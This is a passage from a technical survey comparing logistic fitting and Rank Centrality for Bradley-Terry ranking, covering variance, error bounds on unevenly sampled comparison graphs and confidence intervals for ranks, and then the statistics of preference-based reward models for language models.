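For logistic fitting, each opponent contributes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. The total is (m/2)(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.17m, so the variance is 1/(0.17Lm), or about 5.9/(Lm).

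For Rank Centrality, the sum of w_i w_j is (m/2)(1 + 9) = 5m, and the sum of w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j) is (m/2)(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.7m. The variance is 5m/(L × 0.49m²), or about 10.2/(Lm). Rank Centrality therefore needs about 1.7 times as many comparisons as logistic fitting to estimate this score equally well. With 40 opponents and ten comparisons against each, the standard deviation is 0.12 for logistic fitting and 0.16 for Rank Centrality.

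The extra variance comes from the weights:

| Opponents | Share of the information | Weight in the chain | Share of the chain's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 74% | 2 | 10% |
| Strength 9 | 26% | 10 | 90% |

Comparisons with the strong group carry about a quarter of the information about the item's score, but they produce nine tenths of the noise in the chain's estimate.

The chain is much more efficient for an item of strength 9 facing the same opponents. Its variance is 6.2/(Lm), only 5% higher than that of logistic fitting, which is still 5.9/(Lm). The gap is small because the chain's weights are now 10 and 18, which differ by less than a factor of two. The chain is therefore inefficient mainly for weak items.

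This also makes the size of the difference depend on how error is measured. If half the items have strength 1 and half have strength 9, the chain's mean squared error in the scores is 39% higher than logistic fitting's. If error is measured in strengths, as in the 2012 analysis of Rank Centrality, strong items account for most of the error and the difference is only 6%. That probably helps explain why Negahban, Oh and Shah saw almost no difference in their simulations, although the item strengths varied by a factor of up to ten.

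The same formulas apply to scores spread evenly over an interval. The second and third columns give the mean squared error multiplied by npL, and the last two give the chain's variance relative to that of logistic fitting:

| Dynamic range | Logistic fitting | Rank Centrality | Ratio, weakest item | Ratio, strongest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
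| 5 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 3.91 | 1.04 |

At a range of 2, where strengths differ by up to a factor of about seven, the choice of method changes the mean squared error by 9%. At a range of 5, the chain needs twice as many comparisons to reach the same average error, although the loss for the strongest item is only 4%. In the 2017 simulations, which used strengths between 0.5 and 1, the predicted difference is about 1% even for the weakest item, which is too small to notice in a plot.

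### Reweighting the chain

Since the extra variance comes from the chain's weights, changing them can remove it. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, divide the contribution of each comparison to the transition probabilities by a positive number f. For pairs, the probability of moving from i to j becomes

P_ij = (1/d) × k_ji / f_ij,

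where k_ji is the number of times j beat i and d is large enough to keep the probabilities of staying put from becoming negative. The number f_ij must be the same in both directions.

The choice of symmetric f doesn't bias the method. With exact probabilities, detailed balance holds for every such f, so the stationary distribution is still proportional to the true strengths.

The variance does depend on f. In the error formula, each surprise now has the weight (w_i + w_j)/f_ij. Setting f_ij = w_i + w_j makes all these weights equal to one, as in logistic fitting, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no other choice gives a lower variance. In the example, f is 2 for the equal opponents and 10 for the strong ones. The variance becomes

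(m/2)(1/4 + 9/100) / (L [(m/2)(0.5/2 + 0.9/10)]²) = 0.17m / (L × (0.17m)²),

which is 5.9/(Lm), the same as for logistic fitting.

The best weights depend on the unknown strengths, so Fan and colleagues first estimate the strengths by running the chain with equal weights. They then set f_ij to the sum of the estimated strengths of i and j and find the stationary distribution again. The weights only need to be roughly right. If the first step put the strong opponents at 12 instead of 9, the variance would be 5.95/(Lm) instead of 5.88/(Lm).

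For pairwise data, this method is the iterated method of Maystre and Grossglauser stopped after one reweighting. The newer result shows that, on evenly sampled graphs, one reweighting is enough to give the same large-sample variance as logistic fitting. The two estimates still differ on any given data set, but by much less than the noise in either. An analyst can therefore match the precision of logistic fitting by running eigenvector software twice.

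Fan and colleagues also cover choices among more than two items, where the best f is the total strength of the items on offer. Here equal weights can lose precision even if all strengths are equal. When people fully rank three equally strong items L times, the variance of a score is 18/(7L) with the best weights and 8/(3L) with equal weights, which is about 4% higher. The best weights differ because a choice from three items and a choice from the remaining two carry different amounts of information.

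### Confidence intervals for ranks

Knowing the variances makes it possible to say how certain a rank is. This is harder than finding the uncertainty of one score, because an item's rank depends on every other item's score as well. Gao and colleagues give a procedure based on logistic fitting:

1. Build an ordinary 95% interval for the score of the item of interest, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.
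2. Build wider intervals for all the other items, extending slightly more than √(2 log n) standard errors to each side, so that they probably all contain the true scores at once.
3. Count the intervals that lie entirely above the item's own interval, and those that lie entirely below it. If there are n₁ above and n₂ below, the rank is between n₁ + 1 and n − n₂.

Even 1,000 comparisons per item can leave a rank very uncertain when many items have similar scores. With 200 items of similar strength, for example, the standard error of each score is 2/√1000 = 0.063. The interval for the item being ranked extends 0.12 to each side and the intervals for the others about 0.21, so its fitted score must differ from another item's by about 0.33 before the procedure counts one of them as better. If 12 items are ahead and 150 are behind by more than that, the item's rank is somewhere between 13 and 50.

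The intervals have the right coverage only in large samples. An item with more comparisons gets a shorter interval. An interval derived from the earlier bounds on the largest error would have the same length for every item and depend on an unknown constant.

Fan and colleagues build similar tools from the spectral estimates, including intervals for ranks. They also test whether a given item belongs in the top K, and whether an item's rank or the whole top-K set differs between two data sets. They describe their two-sample tests as the first effective ones for ranks, and apply the methods to statistics journals and films. For n items, one earlier approach to such intervals required at least about n² comparisons per compared pair, or 40,000 when n is 200. Another required a power of log n comparisons per compared pair. The spectral version works with one, as long as each item has enough opponents.

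## The two methods on unevenly sampled comparisons, 2018 to 2026

Real comparison data are rarely sampled evenly. Chess players often meet opponents from their own country, as Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) point out in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*. A data set that gains new items halfway through collection has more comparisons among the old items than among the new ones. Earlier bounds on the average error covered general connected graphs, but the sharp bounds on per-item error assumed even sampling. Extending the per-item bounds to uneven sampling took until 2026 and required different arguments for the two methods.

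### Why the proofs for even sampling fail

The proofs that leave out one item at a time work only if the errors of each item's opponents mostly cancel and every item takes part in only a small share of the comparisons.

In a clustered graph, the opponents' errors may not cancel. Suppose there are two clusters of 100 equally strong items, and people compare every pair within a cluster once but make only 16 comparisons between the clusters. The effective resistance between two items in different clusters is about 0.084, so the standard deviation of their score difference is about 2√0.084 = 0.58. It would be about 0.28 if the opponents' errors cancelled, since each item has about 100 comparisons. Any error in the 16 comparisons between clusters shifts a whole cluster's scores up or down, and averaging over opponents in the same cluster can't remove that shift.

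Hubs cause a different problem, because leaving out an item that appears in half of all comparisons changes every other estimate. Lee and colleagues note that the 2021 variance results of Gao, Shen and Zhang extend to unequal sampling only if the ratio between the highest and lowest sampling probabilities stays bounded.

### When extra comparisons weaken a guarantee

An extra comparison never raises an effective resistance and never lowers the spectral gap of the Laplacian. It can lower the gap of the Rank Centrality chain, because the chain divides every move by d_max, the largest number of opponents. Take four equally strong items in a ring, with the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A compared equally often, and then add the pair A–C:

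| | Ring | Ring plus A–C |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian's gap | 2 | 2 |
| Chain's gap | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Resistance A to C | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resistance A to B | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Resistance B to D | 1 | 1 |

Adding the new pair makes some score differences more certain and none less certain. Yet the error bounds for Rank Centrality include a factor of one over the Markov chain's spectral gap, and this factor grows by 50%. Lee and colleagues give a similar example for the normalised Laplacian, which divides by each item's number of opponents.

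A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse estimate. Let e_i be the error in item i's score, y_ij the share of comparisons that i won against j, and p_ij the true probability. When errors are small and every compared pair met equally often, the two methods approximately satisfy these equations, with sums over i's opponents:

logistic fitting: Σ_j (y_ij − p_ij) = Σ_j p_ij(1 − p_ij)(e_i − e_j),

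Rank Centrality: Σ_j (w_i + w_j)(y_ij − p_ij) = Σ_j [w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)](e_i − e_j).

If every strength is 1, the right side of the first equation is ¼ Σ_j (e_i − e_j). The second equation is the first multiplied by 2, so the errors are the same. This holds on any connected graph, even if the chain's gap is tiny.

When strengths are unequal, extra comparisons can make the scores from Rank Centrality's unweighted chain less precise. The earlier item of strength 1 met m opponents L times each, half of them of strength 1 and half of strength 9. With the equal opponents alone, both methods have a variance of 8/(Lm), treating the opponents' strengths as known. Adding the strong group doubles the number of comparisons, which lowers the variance of logistic fitting to 5.9/(Lm) but raises that of Rank Centrality to 10.2/(Lm).

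### Per-item bounds for logistic fitting, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo bounded the per-item error of penalized logistic fitting on general graphs. Their bound depends on the Laplacian's spectral gap and on the ratio between the largest and smallest number of opponents, so it weakens when a few items have far more opponents than the rest, even if every other item has plenty of comparisons. Fang and colleagues note that the bound is also not the best possible on evenly sampled graphs. Bong and Rinaldo studied the existence and consistency of the likelihood estimate on general graphs the same year, but they used a different error measure, so their result doesn't control the error of the worst item.

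In 2023, Han, Xu and Chen took another approach, graph chaining, which measures connectivity by the unnormalised Cheeger constant. Every division of the items into two groups gives a ratio, the number of comparisons between the groups divided by the number of items in the smaller group. The constant is the lowest of these ratios. If two clusters of 100 items each have 500 comparisons between them, dividing the items by cluster gives 500/100 = 5, however many comparisons there are within the clusters.

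The ordinary Cheeger constant divides the number of comparisons linking a group of items to the rest by the total number of comparisons involving the group's items, with comparisons inside the group counted twice. With 500 comparisons between the clusters and 500 inside each, the ratio is 500/1,500 = 0.33. With 5,000 inside each, it falls to 500/10,500 = 0.05. Fang and colleagues identify this as a weakness for uneven graphs, since adding comparisons can make the graph look less connected.

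The chaining argument starts with a group of the most overrated items. Logistic fitting makes expected wins equal observed wins for every item, and therefore for any group. Results inside the group cancel, so the group can be overrated relative to its outside opponents only to the extent that luck gave it extra wins against them. Many of those opponents must then be overrated by almost as much, and they join the group. A second group grows the same way from the most underrated items. Once each group contains more than half of all items, the two overlap, so a limited number of small steps connects the highest error to the lowest.

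For graphs with a fixed number of clusters and a bounded dynamic range, the per-item error provably goes to zero if the smallest comparison probability is well above (log n)³/n. For other uneven graphs, Han and colleagues write in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the conditions are hard to check and concrete error rates hard to obtain.

Yanxi Chen's 2023 analysis instead uses the effective resistance between two items to bound the error in their score difference. These pairwise bounds are more informative than a single bound for the worst item, because two well-connected items get a small bound even if a third is isolated. But the proof follows gradient descent from the true scores to the estimate, and needs an extra condition on the graph to keep the errors from accumulating. That condition involves quantities that are hard to calculate for an arbitrary graph.

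### An adversary who can only add comparisons

The semi-random model lies between even sampling and arbitrary graphs. *Top-K Ranking with a Monotone Adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a version that starts with an evenly sampled random graph. An adversary sees this graph and can add any pairs but cannot remove any. People then make the comparisons. The adversary represents whatever makes real data uneven, and a guarantee against it covers every pattern of additions.

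Their remedy is to give each compared pair a weight a_ij between 0 and 1 and to maximise

Σ a_ij k_ij log σ(s_i − s_j),

where k_ij is the number of times i beat j. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the weights make the spectral gap of the weighted Laplacian as large as possible, subject to limits on each item's total weight. The upper limit is essential. Without it, the best choice would be a weight of 1 on every pair, since adding weight never lowers this gap.

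Good weights exist because the graph still contains the even sample. Giving its pairs a weight of 1 and the added pairs a weight of 0 would restore a gap of at least np/2 with high probability. The algorithm doesn't need to identify the evenly sampled pairs, which are unknown. It searches over all permitted weights and reaches at least half of the largest possible gap, in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. Fitting with the weighted likelihood then has guarantees similar to those for even sampling.

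This protection discards information, because it lowers the weight of some comparisons to make the graph easier to analyse. If the BTL model holds, every result is equally trustworthy, and in large samples no set of weights gives more precise scores than weighting every comparison by 1.

### Rank Centrality against the adversary

Lee and colleagues studied the spectral method against a similar but somewhat weaker adversary. Before any sampling, this adversary chooses a probability q_ij for each pair, at least as high as a base value p, and the pairs are then sampled independently. Lee and colleagues proved that, under two main conditions, unmodified Rank Centrality keeps the per-item bound for even sampling.

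One is that no item's comparisons are too concentrated. For each item i,

n Σ_j q_ij² ≤ s (Σ_j q_ij)²

must hold for some fixed constant s. If the probabilities are themselves drawn at random between 0 and 1, any s above 4/3 is enough for most items in large data sets. An item violates the condition if, as n grows, most of its comparisons go to a vanishing share of the other items.

The other condition is that the chain's spectral gap stays above a constant γ with high probability. The largest error in the strengths, divided by the largest strength, is then at most

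(c₁/γ + c₂) × √(log n/(npL)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and L is the number of comparisons per compared pair. The formula contains the base probability p, so the added comparisons earn no credit, but they do no damage to the rate either.

The second condition holds for some clustered graphs. Suppose there are two equal clusters of equally strong items, and pairs are compared with probability q inside a cluster and p between clusters. On a large, dense graph the chain's gap is about p/(p + q), which is 0.5 when q = p and 0.1 when q = 9p. The gap stays above a positive constant as long as q is at most a fixed multiple of p. Lee and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of equal clusters, provided that np is at least a constant times (log n)⁵. Even if that constant were 1, a million items would need a p of about one half. They attribute this requirement to a theorem they borrowed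 about the eigenvalues of clustered graphs, not to the method itself.

The main theorem also has very large constants. It requires np to be at least 10,240κ²/γ² × log n, where κ is the largest ratio between two strengths and γ is the gap. With equal strengths and a gap of 0.5, that is impossible with fewer than about 540,000 items, even if people compare every pair.

### Reweighting the chain to restore its gap

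When the Markov chain's spectral gap vanishes, Lee and colleagues apply the weights of Yang and colleagues to the transition probabilities. Each pair's weight is the same in both directions, so the chain built from exact preference probabilities still recovers the strengths. These weights depend on the comparison graph and are meant to balance it. The two-step estimator of Fan and colleagues instead uses weights based on the strengths to reduce variance.

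The resulting bound has two terms. If L is at least 10,240κ², the relative error is at most

c₁ √(log n/(npL)) + c₂ √(n log n/((np)³L)).

Apart from constants, the second term is √n/(np) times the first. It is no larger than the first if np is at least about √n, or roughly 100 opponents per item in the base sample of 10,000 items. With 20 opponents, it is five times the first. Under even sampling, a constant times log n opponents is enough. Lee and colleagues say that a better proof might close this gap, so the extra term is not evidence that the weighted chain does badly on sparse graphs.

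Two simulations compared the weighted and unweighted chains on 30 to 135 items, with results given as the median of 25 runs. In the first, the items were split into three equal blocks. Every pair within the first block and every pair between the first and second was compared, but no pair between the first and third. Each remaining pair was compared with probability 2 log n/n, where n is the number of items. With 135 items, an item in the first block has 89 opponents, while one in the third has about 6 or 7 on average. As items were added, the unweighted chain's spectral gap shrank towards zero, while weighting kept it roughly constant. Weighting also gave a smaller per-item error, especially with more items. The algorithm assigned low weights to the first block.

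The second simulation used evenly sampled graphs with the same probability of 2 log n/n. Weighting again increased the chain's gap but did not reduce the error, so a larger gap doesn't reliably indicate a better estimate. The theorems also don't cover the three-block design, because some of its pairs could not be compared. Its good result therefore shows that the theorems' conditions are stricter than necessary.

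### A bound with two terms

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed a general theory of per-item error on uneven graphs as an open problem. Three of the four researchers published one for logistic fitting the following month. Han and colleagues assume a bounded dynamic range and a connected graph whose Laplacian has a spectral gap λ₂ that grows faster than (log n)². With probability at least 1 − n⁻², the error in every fitted score difference is then at most a constant times

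√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where R_ij is the effective resistance between items i and j. The constant depends on the dynamic range.

The first term follows from the rule that the variance of a score difference is proportional to its resistance. The logarithm makes the bound hold for all pairs at once. The second term is needed because that rule treats expected wins as a linear function of the scores. The logistic function is curved, so every compared pair adds a small correction that depends on the square of its error.

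The proof uses the electrical picture again to add up these corrections. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the correction from another pair affects the difference between i and j in proportion to the voltage across that pair. In a well-connected graph, most nodes have almost the same voltage. Han and colleagues showed that the total deviation of the voltages from their median is at most 4(1 + log n)/λ₂, which limits the corrections' combined effect. They also avoided Chen's extra condition by taking a single step from the true scores towards the estimate and bounding the remaining distance directly.

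A simpler version applies when each pair has its own probability of being compared. Let p_min be the smallest of these. If n × p_min grows faster than (log n)², the largest error in any score difference is at most a constant times

√(log n/(n p_min)) + (log n)²/(n p_min),

which goes to zero. There is no limit on how much more often people compare some pairs than others. The reason is that the uneven graph contains an evenly sampled graph with probability p_min, and extra comparisons can only raise λ₂ and lower the resistances. One comparison per selected pair is enough.

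The same argument covers the adversary of Yang and colleagues, because the main theorem holds for any fixed graph. Unweighted logistic fitting therefore withstands an adversary who adds pairs to a sufficiently dense even sample. When n × p_min is well above (log n)³, the first term dominates and the guarantee has the same rate as under even sampling. The theorem still requires the results to be independent once the pairs are fixed, so it does not apply if people repeat a comparison only when its result surprises them.

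Convergence can be slow even on an evenly sampled graph. Han and colleagues simulated n items with scores spread over an interval of length 3, selecting each pair with probability p = 0.75/√n and comparing each selected pair once. The largest error in any score difference fell from 4.08 with 2,048 items to 2.31 with 16,384. The second figure is the maximum over about 134 million pairs, so typical errors were much smaller, but the full ranking was still unreliable.

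### Two hubs

The second term might look like an artifact of the proof. Han and colleagues show that it is sometimes real, with an example that they credit GPT-6 with identifying. Two hubs are each compared L times with each of n − 2 outer items, and no other pairs meet. The hubs have scores of log 2 and −log 2 and the outer items have scores of 0, so the stronger hub wins two thirds of its comparisons and the weaker hub wins one third. The error in the fitted difference between the hubs is approximately

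3Z/√((n − 2)L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The first part is random and shrinks as outer items are added. The second part is a bias that exaggerates the difference between the hubs, and it does not depend on n at all. Each new outer item provides more evidence about the hubs, but it also brings a new unknown score that has to be estimated from only 2L comparisons.

With 2,048 items, the formula gives:

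| Comparisons per pair, L | Average size of random part | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 201 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| 2,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |

At L = 50, each hub has 102,300 comparisons and each outer item has 100. A 95% interval based only on the variance would contain the true difference about 64% of the time. The estimate is still accurate, with a bias of 0.015 in a true difference of 1.39. In simulations, the error followed the predicted size on both sides of the crossover at L = 201.

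In this example, the earlier theorems require a larger L than the new one. Apart from constants, the new theorem requires L to be well above (log n)², which is 58 for 2,048 items. Chen's theorem, checked with a criterion from the new paper, requires (log n)³, or about 440. The 2024 theorem of Yang and colleagues, with all weights equal to 1, requires n⁴(log n)², or about 10¹⁵. All three theorems concern the same estimator on the same graph, so the differences come entirely from the proofs.

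### Smaller errors, worse intervals

The bias matters whenever some items have far more comparisons than the rest. Han and colleagues took an evenly sampled graph of 8,192 items, each compared with about 68 others, and gave 20 of them more comparisons. As the probability of comparing these 20 with any other item rose from 0.008 to 0.8, the mean absolute error in the score differences among them fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference much less often. For the other items, coverage stayed close to 95%.

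The extra comparisons made the intervals for the 20 items much narrower but did not remove the bias from their less well-measured opponents. Han and colleagues require λ₂² × R_ij to grow faster than (log n)⁴ for a normal approximation to hold. Pairs with very low resistance are the most likely to fail this condition, and they often contain the items an analyst cares about most. Han and colleagues suggest that such pairs may need a bias correction, but they don't provide one.

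This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For independently sampled pairs, the corresponding condition compares (log n)⁴ with the ratio of (n p_min)² to the largest expected number of opponents. With 8,192 items, (log n)⁴ is about 6,600. The ratio is only about 68 in the original even design, yet the intervals there worked well.

A network of professional tennis matches from 1980 to 2024 is uneven in a more realistic way. After players with few matches are excluded, it contains 1,076 players, 63,314 pairs and 124,005 matches. The number of matches per player ranges from 21 to 1,503, with a median of 146. Han and colleagues fitted scores to the real results, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated new results for the same matches 1,000 times. This tests the estimator on a real graph, but it doesn't test whether the BTL model describes tennis, because the simulated results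 were generated from that model.

The predicted standard deviation of a score difference ranged from 0.095 to 0.638 across all pairs of players, and in a sample of 90 pairs the actual errors rose with it. For nine pairs, four of which had never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true difference 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. The part of the error that the straight-line approximation misses was 1.6% to 10.3% of the predicted standard deviation.

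The theorem's bound is too loose here to have justified this confidence on its own. The relevant spectral gap, with each match weighted by p(1 − p), is about 2, and (log n)² is 49, so the second term of the bound is about 24 before any constants. That is nearly five times the range of the players' scores.

### Which guarantees exist for each method

The table lists the per-item results for uneven graphs. All of them need a bounded dynamic range for their rates to hold as stated.

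| Method | Year | Main requirement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with penalty | 2022 | Large Laplacian gap | Worsens with the degree ratio |
| Logistic, by chaining | 2023 | Enough comparisons across every division | Conditions hard to check outside clustered graphs |
| Logistic, by resistance | 2023 | Extra compatibility condition | Condition hard to check |
| Logistic, reweighted | 2024 | Even sample inside the graph | Weights discard information |
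| Rank Centrality | 2026 | Chain's gap above a constant | No result when the gap vanishes |
| Rank Centrality, reweighted | 2026 | Even sample inside the graph | Matches the even-sampling rate only on dense graphs |
| Logistic, unmodified | October 2026 | Laplacian gap well above (log n)² | Bias can spoil intervals |

Logistic fitting has the more general theory. Its strongest theorem uses the spectral gap of the Laplacian, which extra comparisons cannot reduce, but the theorem for unmodified Rank Centrality uses the spectral gap of the Markov chain, which can shrink as comparisons are added. Fang and colleagues report that, under regularity conditions, the two-step spectral estimator matches the large-sample precision of logistic fitting on fixed graphs too.

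Rank Centrality can match logistic fitting on graphs with a spectral gap close to zero, even though no theorem covers this case. For example, when items are compared only with their neighbours in a long line, the gap is close to zero, but the two methods return the same scores.

These studies also don't show how much precision the unweighted chain loses on realistic uneven data. Lee and colleagues simulated only spectral methods, and Han and colleagues simulated only logistic fitting, so neither compared the two methods on the same graph.

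## Logistic fitting of reward models that read text, 2017 to 2026

The theorems on uneven graphs cover a fixed list of items that comparisons connect into one graph. Preference data for language models don't fit that description, because annotators keep getting new prompts and rarely see the same response twice. Developers still use logistic fitting for these data, but they fit a single function that computes scores from the text instead of a separate score for each item.

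### From video clips to ranked responses

Christiano and colleagues took this approach in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Their neural network assigned a reward to each moment of a video clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. The BTL formula turned the difference between two clips' scores into a probability. Training adjusted the network to make the recorded choices more probable, and the network could then assign rewards to movements that nobody had judged.

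*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, published in 2022. Existing models wrote K responses to each prompt, and an annotator ranked them. OpenAI split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses gave six pairs, and fitted the reward model to those pairs.

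When a pair of responses receives only one judgement, it isn't obvious what a preference probability of 75% means. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other. In their model, each response has a true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the BTL formula follows. An annotator who always favours long answers would violate the independence assumption, because their biases would be related across responses.

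### The loss and its gradient

For each pair, let r_c be the score of the chosen response and r_r the score of the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(r_c − r_r),

and training minimises its average over the data. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

−(1 − σ(r_c − r_r)) × (∇r_c − ∇r_r),

where ∇r is the direction in which a change of weights raises a score fastest. A training step moves the weights the opposite way, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome.

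| Lead of the chosen response | Loss | Factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The factor is therefore about seven times as large for a pair that the model orders wrongly by 2 as for one that it orders correctly by 2.

The final layer, which developers call a scalar head, turns the language model's features into a score. In the most common design, according to Lambert, the features are the model's hidden state, an internal list of numbers, at the last token (a word or part of a word). The last token is the natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so only its hidden state can depend on the whole response.

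### Epochs, margins and the zero point

According to Lambert, most developers train on the preference data for only one pass to avoid overfitting. Overfitting is a risk partly because the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. A network that has memorised its training pairs can therefore reduce the loss further by widening every gap in score, including those based on an unusual judgement.

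Lambert also lists several variants of the loss, including one with a margin m, −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), under which the chosen response needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. Developers can set a larger margin where the annotator expressed a strong preference, which is information that the choice alone does not record. But a margin changes how leads relate to preference probabilities. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, ordinary logistic fitting converges to a lead of 1.10. A fixed margin of 1 raises the lead to 1.78, which corresponds to 86% under the BTL formula.

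Another variant balances prompts that have different numbers of comparisons. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses contributes 36 pairs to the loss, while a prompt with four contributes six.

These losses depend only on score differences, so none of them fixes the zero of the scale. Developers who want centred scores can subtract the average score after training, or add a small penalty on (r_c + r_r)² during training. The penalty pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are poor, so it adds no evidence about how responses to different prompts compare.

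### Why separate scores fail

Typical preference data are far too sparse for the earlier methods, which would have to treat every response as an item with its own score. Sun and colleagues point out that n responses take part in only n/2 comparisons, because each response is compared with only one other, once. Item scoring needs at least about n log n comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of different language models, easily meets this requirement when each model is an item. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

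When each of n responses is compared only once, the comparison graph consists of n/2 separate edges. One response on each edge has won its only comparison, so logistic fitting has no finite solution, and the winner is an absorbing state of Rank Centrality's random walk. In every pair, the estimated strength is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, whatever the responses contain.

A ridge penalty makes the scores finite but no more informative. Every pair has the same record, so every winner leads by the same amount, and the analyst's choice of penalty determines that amount. The lead is 2.13 with λ = 0.1 and 0.67 with λ = 1.

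Ranking several responses to each prompt connects those responses, but a single strict ranking still fails Ford's condition. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses, so that each beats every response below it. Wherever we divide the ranking, no response in the lower part has beaten one in the upper part. Logistic fitting therefore makes all three gaps between adjacent scores infinite. The random walk can only move up the ranking, so it ends at the top response and gives strengths of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which don't separate the bottom three responses. With a ridge penalty, the scores depend only on the win totals, which are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, so every ranking of four responses in the data set produces the same four scores.

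More annotators would help only where they disagreed with one another, and separate scores would still not cover new responses.

### Features as links between prompts

A shared function avoids these problems because each comparison provides evidence about features that many responses have in common. In the simplest version, φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describes a prompt and response, and the reward is the weighted sum θᵀφ(x, y). The probability that y₁ beats y₀ is then σ(θᵀz), where

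z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀).

Liu and colleagues note that this is logistic regression on feature differences. In item scoring, each comparison had a row such as (1, −1, 0). Here the row is the feature difference z, and there are d unknown weights regardless of how many responses the data contain.

Suppose annotators compare two responses to each of 100 prompts. The two responses are alike except that one includes a worked example. If the response with the example wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, the fitted weight of this feature is log(60/40) = 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.20. The weight applies to any new response, even though each response in the data was compared only once.

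At the maximum likelihood estimate, each feature's total over the chosen responses equals its expected total under the model. This is the earlier equation of observed and expected wins, with features in place of items.

Some weights can't be estimated however much data there is. A feature of the prompt alone has the same value for both responses, so it cancels from z. Comparisons between responses to different prompts could reveal its weight, and Zhu and colleagues' theory and Sun and colleagues' theory both allow such pairs. The weights of two features that always change together can't be separated either, for example if the longer response is always the more accurate one. Both cases correspond to a disconnected comparison graph.

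Infinite estimates can also return, because if some set of weights orders every training pair correctly, scaling those weights up always reduces the loss. Such weights exist whenever the rows z are linearly independent, which requires at most d comparisons. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that, for rows in general position, such weights exist about half the time with 2d comparisons even if coin flips decide the outcomes. The final layer of a reward model based on LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so it could perfectly fit about 8,000 random judgements.

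### A covariance that contains the Laplacian

To measure the error of logistic fitting with fixed features, Zhu and colleagues use a matrix S, the average of zzᵀ over all N comparisons. They call it the data covariance. If e is the list of errors in the fitted weights, then zᵀe is the error in the score difference of one compared pair, and

eᵀSe = the average of (zᵀe)² over the comparisons.

The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features and that the scores lie between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

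√(eᵀSe) ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/N),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ = σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). The number of responses doesn't appear. What matters is the number of comparisons per feature.

Item scoring is a special case. Give each of n items its own indicator feature, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all others. A comparison between items i and j then has a z with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The matrix zzᵀ has 1 in the diagonal places of i and j, and −1 in the two places where their rows and columns cross. Adding these matrices over all comparisons puts each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number of comparisons for each pair off it. That sum is the Laplacian Λ, so

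S = Λ/N.

If annotators compare each pair of three responses ten times, the rows of S are (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67). With n indicator features, the bound on eᵀSe is of order n/N, which matches the bound Shah and colleagues had proved for item scores on any connected graph.

The resistance rule carries over as well. If responses are of nearly equal quality and N is much larger than d, the variance of a fitted score difference zᵀθ is approximately

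4 zᵀ(NS)†z,

where † again marks the pseudo-inverse. With indicator features, this is four times the effective resistance between two items. With general features, it is small whenever the data contain many differences similar to z, even if both responses are new. In the example with 100 pairs, NS is 100 and z is 1, so the standard deviation is 0.2. Between two responses to different prompts, the item-level resistance would be infinite.

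### The bound at the size of a real model

The table gives the bound for 4,096 features, with C set to 1 and the small term log(1/δ) left out. The last column gives the largest possible error from declaring every pair equal without looking at any data.

| Scores between | 100,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons | Calling every pair equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| −2 and 2 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 4 |
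| −5 and 5 | 30 | 9.6 | 10 |

The bound is informative with 100,000 comparisons if scores have a narrow range and C is close to 1, but it is almost uninformative even with a million if scores range from −5 to 5. This is because the factor 1/γ counts every comparison as if it carried as little information as a very one-sided one. For nearly equal responses, the variance rule predicts a root-mean-square error of 2√(d/N), which is 0.40 with 100,000 comparisons and 0.13 with a million. Liu and colleagues report that a model the size of LLaMA 70B has 8,192 features. That number of features raises all these errors by about 40%.

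Real reward models differ from the theory in two ways, one that should make estimation harder and one that should make it easier. Developers usually train the whole language model along with the head, so the features change during training and there are billions of adjustable weights. Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed to simplify the analysis. However, they expect the features of meaningful text to lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than d. If only 50 directions mattered, the variance rule would predict an error of 0.045 with 100,000 comparisons.

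### What a ranking of K responses is worth

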